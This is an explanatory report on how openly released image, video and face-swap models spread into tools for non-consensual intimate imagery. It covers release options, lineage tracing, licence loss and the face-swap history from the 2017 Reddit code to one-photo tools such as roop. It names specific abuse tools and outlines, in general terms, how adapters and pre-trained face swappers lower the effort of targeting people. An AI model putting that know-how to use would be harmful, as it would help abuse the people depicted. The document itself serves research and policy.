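# How released generative models and code spread into misuse tools

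## Released code, weights and the people who adapt them

A generative model is a program that produces new images, video, speech or text after training on a large collection of examples. Some developers keep their models on their own servers. Others publish the code or the trained model, which anyone can then copy, change and share. Many people do this for harmless purposes, but some build tools for abuse.

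In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user posted a program for putting one person's face on another person's body in a video. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first face-swapping algorithm to become widely available. By 15 December somebody had copied the code to the code-sharing site GitHub, and by January 2025 that version had itself been copied 1,006 times, according to the *deepfakes_faceswap* listing on Ecosyste.ms. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) gathered 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people from one forum in early 2026. An automated detector attributed about 58% of the wholly synthetic images and at least two thirds of the videos to models that anyone can download. How fast such tools spread, and which of the original developers' decisions slowed them, is relevant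 to how companies should release more capable models.

### The harms

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means sexual images or videos of real people made with AI without those people's consent. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) define it more broadly to include sharing such images and threatening to make or share them. They avoid the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because activists object that "pornography" implies consent.

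When the person shown is a child, the material is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CSAM and nonconsensual sexual images of adults overlap technically, but developers have different ways to address them. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that consent is never in question with CSAM, and that developers can check training data against existing law enforcement databases of known images. A sexual image of an adult, however, doesn't show whether that adult agreed to it.

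Voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's speech, can be used for fraud and impersonation. *Deepfake Defences*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes fake audio in which the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seemed to criticise Armistice Day parades. It also describes a faked video call after which a finance worker at a multinational firm transferred money.

Fraud works only if the victim believes the fake. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy proposal from the advocacy group Control AI, counts something as a deepfake only if a reasonable person would mistake it for real. This definition fits scam calls well but NCII rather badly, because many of the tools that Ding and Suresh examined mark their output as fake and the person depicted suffers anyway. A label or watermark could therefore considerably reduce voice fraud while leaving most of the harm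 of NCII in place.

### What a developer can release

People often speak of a model as open or closed, but a developer has several separate things to give away.

The least a developer can release is a paper describing the method. Someone with the right skills, data and hardware can try to rebuild the model from the paper, but this may take months or fail. Code provides the actual instructions for training or running the model. Training code for a large model is of little use to someone who lacks the data and computing power. The small face-swap networks of 2017 needed much less of both, and the Reddit user made them easier still to use by offering two packages, one with the source code alone and one of about 300 megabytes that included training images and an already trained model.

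*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, points out that access to training data is not the same as access to source code. A well-funded stranger could use the data to train a rival model. Outsiders can also inspect it. LAION-5B, the public image collection used to train the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, was found in December 2023 to contain CSAM, and its maintainers released a corrected version in August 2024.

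The weights matter most for misuse. They are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces. Anyone who has them can train the model further and run it on a private machine where nobody else sees the requests. A safety filter shipped with the weights is separate software that users can choose not to run.

With a hosted interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users type requests into a website, or send them from another program through an API (a channel for requests between programs), and get back only the results. According to Miotti and Wasil, this lets the operator require an account, cap the number of requests, keep logs, refuse some requests, expel users, and repair the model after a problem is discovered. These controls don't work on a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

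Developers can offer a model through a hosted service and also release it for download. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes how Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did both: it ran a website called DreamStudio on top of the model and let people download the same model. Any rules on the website applied only to people who used it. For this reason, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which combination of parts the developer publishes, rather than on whether the release is called "open".

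The meaning of "open source" has drifted. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source model comes with information about its training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download history of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that the share of downloads going to models that disclose their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The lack of disclosure makes little difference to someone who wants to misuse a model, since the weights are enough, but it makes it harder to work out why the model can produce what it does.

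### Base models, fine-tunes, adapters and forks

Suppose an illustrator wants a program that drafts backgrounds in her own ink-and-watercolour style. She starts by downloading a base model, a general image generator that can draw a harbour or a forest but not in her style.

She could then fine-tune it, which means training it further on scans of her own drawings. Full fine-tuning can shift every weight a little. The result is a new model of the same size that leans towards her style.

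An adapter gets much of the same effect with less computing and storage. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model keeps its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, for example, holds a million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction, BA, where B is a matrix with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A is a matrix with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. When the program draws, it uses W + BA in place of W. Together B and A hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as W, and the illustrator has to train, store and send only those. Her adapter is a small file that is useless without the base model. Anyone who has both can draw in her style, whether or not she wants them to. The same method works when the training pictures are photographs of one person's face.

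A fork is a separate version of a program made from a copy of its code. Say the illustrator runs her model through a free drawing program, and a friend copies that program's code, adds a button that loads the adapter, and publishes the result under a new name. The friend, not the original programmers, now controls that version. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven people in an open-source face-swap project about the ethics of their work. The freedom to use code for any purpose and the beliefs that technology is neutral and its progress inevitable were central to how these people saw their responsibilities, but forks also came up. One project leader expected that if he built in restrictions, users would move to a fork without them and leave the project's moderators and rules behind. "There is no takesies-backsies," said another contributor, who thought the open licence had settled the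 matter for good.

Derivatives of a release include forks, fine-tunes, adapters, merges (two models blended into one) and compressed versions that run on weaker hardware. A release, its derivatives and the tools people build on them form a lineage. The Reddit program had a lineage within about two years. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the technology, lists several face-swap tools on GitHub that descend from the original network, including a point-and-click program that bundles ten implementations.

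### From developer to user

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the route from a released model to an abusive video as a supply chain. A developer trains a model and publishes the weights. A model host stores them and makes them easy to find. Modifiers download them, make derivatives and upload these to the host, where other modifiers may build on them. App makers add a simple interface to a derivative. Users may then need only a photograph, although those with some technical skill can skip the app and go straight to the host.

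Far more people adapt models than develop them, though the available counts are rough and do not all measure the same thing. In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found ten families of general-purpose open-weight video model, from at most ten developers, with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face. The main hosts they name are Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024. That figure counts files rather than people and covers adapters for every purpose, including illustrators' styles. Ding and Suresh found about 7,200 code projects by searching GitHub for "deepfake" in 2025. They describe most of these as meant for sexual content, though a keyword search will also catch some tools for detecting fakes.

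Nudification apps make a sexual image of a person from an ordinary photograph. Kamachee and colleagues refer to dozens of these apps, while Ding and Suresh count more than 200 tools. Miotti and Wasil put the potential users in the billions, but that figure includes everyone who could reach such a tool. The research company Graphika measured over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023.

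Kamachee and colleagues call the developers and the hosts bottlenecks, both because there are few of them and because of what they control. A rule for ten developers and three hosts is easier to write and enforce than a rule for everyone who makes or shares a derivative. The developer chooses the training data, the safeguards and whether to publish the weights, and every derivative starts from those choices. The host decides how easily a stranger can find a harmful derivative. Hosts use this discretion unevenly. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts how GitHub left one well-known face-swap project online, with a notice from its creators against improper use, but quickly disabled others for breaking the site's rules.

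A developer has nearly all of its influence before release, while a host keeps some for as long as people download files from it. The host can't control copies on other sites or on people's own machines.

No rule for large companies would have covered the 2017 face-swap code, which came from one pseudonymous person. Ding and Suresh raise this objection to current policy in general. They argue that filters on text prompts and tests of corporate models are designed for a trustworthy technology with some malicious users, while a good part of the abuse comes from independent tools whose makers intended it. That seems right about the older face-swap tools. The objection is weaker for photorealistic images and video, because the people who modify those models depend on base models that few organisations can afford to train. This makes the case for starting with developers much stronger.

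### Release options

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the choices open to a developer into six levels of access.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still change later |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access to the model | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens step by step | Whatever it has not yet released |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's website | Filters, accounts and the model itself |
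| Cloud or API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The same |
| Downloadable | The weights, usually with code to run them | Only its future versions |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Only its future versions |

From here on, a "closed service" is a model that people can reach only through the hosted or API levels. Open weights start at the "downloadable" level. Staged release moves a model down the table over time: an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would publish the research first, then a hosted version, and the weights last. Developers also change their approach to release. OpenAI championed closed services for years, then released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS, in 2025, which OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* cites as a sign of a wider trend.

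Developers have good reasons to release their work openly. The illustrator can train her adapter without asking a company's permission or sending it her unpublished drawings, and no company can later withdraw the model she works with. Researchers can study a model's insides and test safeguards on it, which a hosted interface mostly prevents. Kamachee and colleagues criticize careless releases, but they count this research among the benefits of open-weight models, along with a wider spread of power over the technology, and they do not conclude that such models do more harm than good. Published code can also be inspected. One face-swap developer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed recalled a closed program, built on the original algorithm, in which somebody had hidden software that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Users of open models also give up less capability than they once did.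 In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

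## How researchers trace copies and time their spread

Nobody keeps a register of what people make from a released model, so researchers reconstruct how copies descend from it using traces that people leave for other reasons: GitHub forks, lines in model descriptions, the weights themselves, finished images, and links in forum posts. Each kind of trace covers a different part of the route from developer to user, and someone who works alone on a private machine may leave none.

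### Fork records on GitHub

When a user presses GitHub's "fork" button, the site records who copied which project and when. A researcher can use a project's address to get a dated list of its forks. The figure of 1,006 copies of the 2017 face-swap code comes from counting forks this way.

A person can also copy a project without using GitHub's fork button, by downloading the code and uploading it again under another name or on another site. GitHub then has no record of the connection. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) proposes looking for such copies in the code's history. Programmers save their work in steps called commits, and two projects with a commit in common almost certainly share an ancestor. If the copier discards the history, the projects have no common commits, but they may still have had an identical top-level folder at some point, and the paper counts that as a fork too. This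 second test would fail if the copier changed one file before the first upload.

Researchers can also use commits to link copies on different sites. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) explains that Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, stores each distinct commit only once, which lets researchers match a GitHub project with its fork on GitLab.

Deletions muddle the dates. ChuckLu (2021), in *What happens to the forks when deleting the original repository?*, quotes GitHub's rule that the forks of a deleted public project remain and one of them becomes the new parent. The apparent origin of a family may therefore be a copy, with a later date than the real original. Copies on people's own computers don't appear in the records at all. They stay there even when the owner of a private project cuts off someone's access, according to GitHub's *What happens to forks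 when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*

### Declared parents on Hugging Face

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on the site and used these declarations to draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen direct children, of which thirteen are compressed versions and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants. Other families span nearly 40 generations. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct children of any model.

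Laufer and colleagues compared models' tags, which list details such as licence, language and task, to see what fine-tuned models inherit from their parents. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each fine-tune would resemble its parent more, because it is one step from its parent and two steps from its sibling. People who fine-tune models seem to push them in the same few directions, such as towards English and looser licences.

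This finding is about how people describe models, not the models' weights or outputs. Some of the likeness between siblings may come from software that fills in the descriptions, since about 30% of derivatives have a model card (the page that documents a model) containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The comparison also left out merges and adapters, including those trained on one person's face.

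Undeclared parents are a bigger problem. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders had logged. Cebrian (2026) used the same data in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* to study models that take in images and answer in text, and about 60% of them had no recorded parent. Cebrian treats these as founders of new families. Some surely are, but a derivative whose uploader left the parent field blank looks the same in the data. Longpre and colleagues found such details missing so often that they paid trained annotators to fill them in for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

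Users of models are not much better informed about where a model came from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that they rarely trace a model's lineage, and that those who check a base model rely on its description and reputation rather than technical inspection. Adapters may be a partial exception, since anyone who wants others to use one has to say which base model it fits.

### Use restrictions that disappear on the way

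A licence can forbid particular uses of a model, such as making sexual images of real people, but most don't. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of Hugging Face models had licences with such clauses, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences, which allow any use. Use restrictions are somewhat more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the top 500 open-weight models had a custom licence with a use policy, and another 3.4%, Google's Gemma models, had a separate policy.

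When a parent model has such terms, its descendants are often released without them. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from company licences with conditions to permissive ones. Gemma's licence bans sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. When a Gemma derivative had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such a ban.

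More licence terms disappear when developers build models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python files that mention any of 9,112 popular models, and checked that the code loads the model rather than just naming it in a comment. They judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links from model to application broke the model's licence. In most of these cases, a permissive licence replaced one written for AI models, often with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence.

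Jewitt and colleagues' 35.5% rate depends heavily on their assumption that an application legally has to carry the model's use terms even if its own code is under another licence. The rate fell to 3.2% when they applied a compatibility table from the European Commission's licensing tool, which has no rules for AI-specific restrictions. A missing clause is also not evidence of abuse, and someone building a nudification app would ignore the clause anyway. The omission matters more for honest downstream developers, who never learn that the restriction existed.

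Missing licence notices also make tracing harder. Even permissive licences require people to keep a notice naming the rights-holder. Where a model came with a complete notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved it, according to Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Researchers can therefore seldom tell from an application's licence files which model it contains.

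### Similarity between weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so researchers can use them to identify a parent model that the uploader didn't declare. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family graph of more than 500 models from their weights alone. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes extending such maps to all public models. Because a model indirectly inherits its ancestors' training data, the maps would also show which models descend from one trained on a contaminated dataset.

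Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test one suspected pair at a time. They need the weights of the supposed parent (θP) and child (θC), the values the parent had before any training (θ0), and a set of test inputs. From these they build a third model, meant to contain whatever the fine-tuning changed:

θΔ = θ0 + θP − θC

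To test whether one model descends from another, researchers can build a third model by adding each weight's starting value to its value in the suspected parent, then subtracting its value in the suspected child. If a weight started at 0.2 and reached 0.9 in the parent and 1.0 in the child, its value in the third model is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.1. The researchers then run test inputs through all three models and turn the responses into lists of numbers. If the child really descends from the parent, the parent's list should roughly equal the sum of the other two. The test produces a similarity score, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as descent.

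Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image generators as well as language models, including cases where someone had deleted some of the weights and retrained the rest to hide the model's origin. Their theorem makes a match necessary for descent but not sufficient, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. They also worry about false claims, in which someone presents a model's grandparent as its parent to take credit for it. The main obstacle to tracing abuse is getting the suspect model's weights, which requires a legal order if an app runs the model on a private server. The score also doesn't show when a model was copied.

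### Classifiers that guess the source of an image

A victim usually has only the image. Some detectors try to identify the model from it, using statistical patterns that different generators leave in their output. Cui and colleagues ran wholly synthetic images through a commercial detector, Hive AI, which returns a ranked list of candidate models with a confidence score for each, and chose the top-ranked model. For each video, they sampled five frames at random and chose the model identified in the majority of them.

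The method gives an answer even when the top candidate barely beats the next one. It identifies a family such as Stable Diffusion, but not the fine-tune or adapter that adapted it for abuse. The evidence Cui and colleagues cite for the detector's accuracy is about telling AI images from real ones, which is probably easier than identifying the source. As a partial check, the most common families among the images were also the most common among the models that forum users linked to.

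The detector also misses many images in which a tool has altered only the clothing in a real photograph, because most of the picture is authentic. Cui and colleagues found 2,363 such images with a detector of their own but left them out of the attribution. Nudification apps, which need the least skill to use, typically edit photographs this way, so the attribution results are weakest for them.

### Links collected from forums

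A forum thread that links to a file shows what the file is meant to be used for, which family trees and weight comparisons do not. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes how commercial tools, open models and instructions circulate through these threads, and argues that earlier studies of apps and model hosts could not show how newcomers learn to make such images.

Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts from archived threads on one forum between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They followed links in the threads and in guides that users shared, and found 4,216 models that were still available. They counted a model as sexual if its publisher described it that way, so they missed sexual models with discreet descriptions, as well as any models behind dead links. Six weeks of posts also can't establish when a model first reached the forum.

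### Lag, share ratio and survival

These traces supply the data for three measures that the following sections use. The lag is the time a release took to turn up in abuse:

lag = date of the first documented harmful derivative − release date

If a developer releases a model on 1 March and the earliest known harmful fine-tune dates from 20 March, the measured lag is 19 days. That figure is an upper bound on the real delay, because someone may have made a harmful fine-tune earlier that no researcher saw.

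The measured lag is an upper bound only if the dates and the parentage are right. Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that same date. A model and a derivative that both date from 2021 would therefore show a lag of zero, however far apart they were released. This doesn't affect lineages that began with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Releases with no documented abuse have no lag to measure, so an average over the others makes the spread look faster than it was for releases in general.

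Lags can differ widely even on one site. Cebrian studied a harmless change, the addition of image reading, and measured the time between a model family's first text model and its first model that reads images. The gap was about one month for Gemma and about 26 months for GLM, a Chinese family.

The share ratio compares a model's popularity for sexual content with its popularity for everything else:

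share ratio = share of sexual content ÷ share of other content

Kamachee and colleagues calculated a share ratio for ten families of video model by dividing each family's share of sexual search hits by its share of non-sexual ones. They searched for each name on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models, with the filter for sexual content off and then on, and counted the difference as sexual hits. Mochi 1, a model from the company Genmo, had 0.70% of the sexual hits and 13.60% of the non-sexual ones, a ratio of about 0.05. A model with equal shares of both would score 1, and the other families with data from these sites scored between 0.67 and 2.33.

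Mochi 1 looks like a real outlier, since its ratio on Reddit was also 0.05, but the exact value is less meaningful. One of the search terms was the bare word "mochi", which is also a Japanese rice cake, so results about the food may have inflated the non-sexual share. The ratio also depends on which models are compared. Without Wan 2.x, the largest family, Mochi's would rise to about 0.08. A low ratio also doesn't mean little abuse, because a small share of a very large total can still be a lot of material.

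For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not search for NCII itself. They assume that models used more for sexual content in general are also used more for NCII. That seems reasonable for photorealistic video, but a model popular for drawn characters could score high on sexual content without being used to depict real people.

Survival measures what a deletion achieves:

survival = deleted models that people can still download ÷ all deleted models

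Calculating the share of deleted models that survive as copies requires a list of everything the host removed, and hosts rarely publish one. Cui and colleagues report that 63.0% of the sexual models that forum users linked to on one archive had been deleted from their original host at least once. This is a share of the linked models, not of all deleted models, so it isn't a survival rate. If an archive holds 63 deleted models, the survival rate is 90% if the hosts deleted 70 in all, but 10% if they deleted 630. Any survival rate is also a lower bound, because searches don't find copies on private drives.

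### What the counts leave out

None of these numbers measures how many victims there are. Downloads come closest to measuring use, but they measure it poorly. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a detector of explicit images, which people probably use to block such material. Longpre and colleagues found that software repeatedly downloads some old models without anyone really using them. To correct for this, they counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and for many comparisons ignored downloads more than a year after a model's creation. The corrected figures still show only that people fetched a file. Some may never open it, and others may use it to make hundreds of images. In the forum data, a single poster accounted for 780 items.

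Forks are an even weaker sign, because many programmers fork a project only to send its owner a correction. The number of search hits depends on the words people choose, and Civitai's search stops counting at 100,000.

The number of abusive models also does not track the number of people harmed. Forum users linked to about 850 sexual adapters of female celebrities, depicting only 492 women. Model counts can also miss victims. Newer video tools can work from one photograph without an adapter, so a classmate or colleague may become a victim without any new model appearing on a host.

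Private use is the largest gap. Someone who downloads a general-purpose model and runs it at home leaves at most a record of one ordinary download. Celebrities are also overrepresented on public sites, because adapters and videos of them attract an audience, while images of private individuals rarely leave the thread or chat where somebody asked for them. Non-celebrities made up only 4.7% of targets in earlier studies, but 55.8% on the forum, where users could request anyone. Even there, Cui and colleagues could not see what people made with nudification apps or what they exchanged in the private Discord and Telegram groups that the threads linked to.

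## Forked code: face swapping from 2017 to one-photo tools

Face swapping is useful to trace first because it began in 2017 and most of its steps have a dated project page. The first step has no lag between release and misuse to measure, because the abuse began before the code was public. The Reddit user "deepfakes", who wrote the program, was already using it to put actresses' faces into pornography. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) cites a press report on these videos dated 11 December 2017. The first copy of the code reached GitHub four days later.

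### From code to app in three weeks

Ecosyste.ms's listing for that first copy reproduces the message the author sent with his code. He called the program "embarrassingly simple" and saw no point in keeping it secret. The copy is under nine kilobytes, far smaller than a typical photograph.

On 19 December other programmers opened a second version, the faceswap project. In their early README (the page that introduces a code project), they complained that the first copy's owner had left simple bugs unfixed for days. A copy of that README survives on GitHub. They published under the Reddit user's name, partly to credit him, and offered to hand the project over to him. The software's future no longer depended on him or on the person who had first copied his code. By March 2025 faceswap had 13,333 forks, according to RepositoryStats.

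Both versions were awkward for people who didn't program. In early January 2018, another Reddit user posted FakeApp, which made the process far easier, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*. The creator promised in the announcement, which Reason quotes, that users could go through every stage "without the need to install Python and other dependencies or parse code". Going from public code to an app for ordinary users had taken about three weeks. The Next Web (2018) reported that the Reddit forum had 15,000 members by 25 January.

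In 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace, which was developing deepfake-detection software, audited the face-swap tools on the open web. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, most of the world's amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight GitHub projects, all versions of the Reddit program. Deeptrace also found that the number of deepfake videos online had doubled between December 2018 and July 2019. Pornography made up 96% of the videos, and all of it depicted women.

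Deeptrace mostly left out the dark web and non-English sites, so it may have missed other code. Even so, two years later, most amateurs were still relying on code that one person had shared. Academic groups could make more realistic videos but did not release their code. "We never publish any of our code," Siwei Lyu, who studied digital forensics at the State University of New York at Buffalo, told the magazine. "It's too dangerous."

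### The Reddit forum and its successor

The code first appeared on the forum r/deepfakes, which lasted about two months before Reddit banned it in early February 2018. Its successor, MrDeepFakes, a pornography site with a discussion forum, opened eight days later. Timmerman and colleagues collected about 20,000 posts from the MrDeepFakes forum, up to August 2021, together with what survived of r/deepfakes.

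People on both forums discussed software more than anything else, with technical questions and advice making up 49.2% of threads on r/deepfakes and 42% on MrDeepFakes. But MrDeepFakes also had a market where people requested videos, either free or for money. Timmerman and colleagues conclude that 98.5% of the demand there was for non-consensual pornography, because 731 of the 742 request threads were in sections for sexual content. They did not check each request for consent. A pornography site will also attract few requests for anything else, so the figure is good evidence about this market but poor evidence about face-swap users in general.

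Timmerman and colleagues call Reddit's ban a cautionary tale. The ban removed the technical help along with the pornography, and both moved to the same site, where people who wanted to learn the software encountered a market for abuse. Some members said they wanted to work in visual effects and saw nowhere else to learn.

The same data also suggest that the ban may have reduced activity. From 2020 to August 2021, MrDeepFakes averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in January 2018. That comparison overstates the ban's effect, though, because novelty was at its height in January 2018 and the count leaves out groups on Discord and Telegram, including a busy Russian one. The smaller community was also more commercial. The Reddit forum had about seven direct requests for paid videos a month, while the paid section of MrDeepFakes had 70 threads in August 2021 alone.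 Outsiders can't tell how many of these led to a sale, since buyers and sellers usually moved to private messages.

MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after more than seven years online. According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, its operator announced that a service provider had cut the site off and that data loss made it impossible to continue.

### DeepFaceLab and its links to the forum

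Many newcomers reached MrDeepFakes through DeepFaceLab, a free face-swap program that its main developer published on GitHub. His collaborators posted a paper about it in May 2020. The developers claimed on the project's page that more than 95% of deepfake videos were made with it. Vice could not verify this figure, but reported in *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’* that makers of viral celebrity parodies and makers of abusive videos both credited the program.

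DeepFaceLab's project page linked to MrDeepFakes eight times. Users had to go there for the main guide, ready-made collections of face pictures or a place to ask questions. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes and found that 17 linked directly to DeepFaceLab or its live-video version, so a viewer could go from a harmless tutorial to a pornography site in two clicks. Users had few other places to ask for help. A search for DeepFaceLab on Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, found 15 questions, six of them answered.

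When Vice asked about these links, one developer replied that the forum had the most complete guide, compiled over years, and that he could not throw it all away. He also argued that his team was building a tool and that its use was "not our responsibility". Henry Ajder, who had led Deeptrace's audit, called the person behind DeepFaceLab abhorrent for linking the project with such platforms.

The "just a tool" defence is much stronger for the code than for the links. A developer who publishes a program can't control what strangers do with it, but he decides where to put the manual. The defence was weaker still for this developer, because Vice saw chats in which he helped people who were clearly making non-consensual pornography.

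DeepFaceLab's GitHub page was archived in November 2024, which made it read-only. People could still copy the code in May 2025, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by About Deepfakes (2025).

### What contributors thought they could refuse

The project that Widder and colleagues studied, which they don't name, also began as a copy of the Reddit code, but it handled support very differently. Its leaders later rewrote the program and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires anyone who shares a changed version to keep the same licence. They published a statement against non-consensual uses and banned people from the project's chat for even discussing sexual content.

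The leaders thought refusing to help was their only real sanction. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one told the researchers. Refusal had some effect because the software was so hard to use, but it worked only on people who revealed what they were making. Another leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from automatic crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him improve the software and he didn't think he could stop the users anyway.

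The leaders had discussed adding a pornography filter or a watermark, but decided against it because anyone could remove either from open code. One contributor thought a restriction would still stop many of the people who wanted abusive videos, because most of them had little interest in how the software worked, and would leave only very good programmers. Most users couldn't remove a filter themselves, but one good programmer could publish a version without it. How much the filter achieves then depends on how easily others can find that version and whether anyone keeps it working. Widder and colleagues leave this question open and recommend studying it.

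The leaders believed the technology was inevitable, so they saw little point in asking such questions. They thought somebody had probably used their software to try to influence an election. One of them responded that those people would have found another app without it. Others pointed to the competing projects and concluded that closing theirs would only delay the technology. If that is right, no individual contributor's work makes any difference, and none of them has much reason to stop.

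Deeptrace's audit counts against the inevitability argument, at least in its simplest form. The competing tools of 2019 were versions of the same code, not independent inventions that would have appeared anyway. But academic groups had their own working methods, and one of them might eventually have published. Inevitability was therefore a fairly good argument for people who joined a project after thousands had copied the code, but a much worse one for the Reddit user in December 2017.

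The contributors also supported openness because they wanted people outside universities and film studios to be able to use the technology for art and satire. One professional thought a competing open project could match the results of leading effects companies. Some argued that wide circulation protects the public, because people who have seen many fakes stop assuming every video is real. This might help against political hoaxes, but not against NCII, which harms the people depicted even when viewers know it is fake.

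Widder and colleagues' main criticism is that open code lets outsiders inspect the program but not how people use it. Outsiders can find a bug or hidden malware and trace it to whoever wrote it, but the code doesn't reveal when someone uses a program that works as intended for abuse. Widder and colleagues also point out that a leader who regretted having no control over users had helped choose the licence that gave up that control.

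Outside pressure had more effect on the project than its licence did. Google had dropped the project from search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. In response, the leaders wrote their public statement and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login. They thought it unfair that a competitor, probably DeepFaceLab, had apparently escaped such measures even though its page sent users to a pornography site for support.

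All this comes from eleven volunteers in a project that the researchers approached because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Developers on other projects may well be less scrupulous.

### One photograph and no training

The early tools required a user to train a separate network for each person he wanted to depict, which unintentionally protected many people. Training took a long time on a powerful computer and needed many pictures of the target, around 250 for most of the apps and services Deeptrace found and about a thousand or more for DeepFaceLab. Celebrities were easy targets because there was so much footage of them.

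The developer of a pre-trained model trains it once, for everybody. The model learns to draw any face with the expression, pose and lighting of a face in another picture. It receives the face as an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate face-recognition network calculates from a photograph. The embedding records what distinguishes the person's face from other people's and leaves out incidental details such as lighting. One photograph is enough to calculate it, and the model's training doesn't need to have included pictures of that person.

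The effort for a user with *n* targets changes accordingly:

older tools: *n* × (collecting many pictures + training)

pre-trained model: *n* × (finding one photograph)

The open-source face recognition project InsightFace released a model of this kind, called inswapper, on 28 November 2022, according to the change log on its project page. Programmers could use it with a single line of code. Its output was only 128 pixels square, but other programs could sharpen it.

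The first popular tool built on it was roop, which its author described as a hobby project for learning about AI. He wrote "No dataset, no training" in an early README, a copy of which is on GitHub. The dates for roop and two projects derived from it come from the *roop*, *roop-unleashed* and *sd-webui-roop* listings on Ecosyste.ms, the same code index as before. The date for an unofficial copy of the model comes from the uploader's Hugging Face profile, *deepinsight*.

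| Step | Date | Days after the model | Days after roop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace releases inswapper | 28 November 2022 | 0 | – |
| roop, a one-click program | 28 May 2023 | 181 | 0 |
| Unofficial copy of the model on Hugging Face | by 3 June 2023 | 187 | 6 |
| roop-unleashed, a fork with more features | 8 June 2023 | 192 | 11 |
| roop add-on for an image generator | 17 June 2023 | 201 | 20 |

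Two other well-known tools, ReActor and FaceFusion, followed. InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025) describes ReActor as a fork of roop that was easier to install and FaceFusion as a more comprehensive program, but gives no date for either.

None of these dates clearly shows how long it took for a release to lead to harm. Roop's author told users to get consent and built in a check against misuse, and the developers described measures against nudity in a later README on GitHub. The closest thing to a harmful derivative in the table is roop-unleashed, which its developer advertised as "uncensored". But that wording comes from a later README, which also advises users to get consent, so it doesn't establish what the fork allowed in June 2023.

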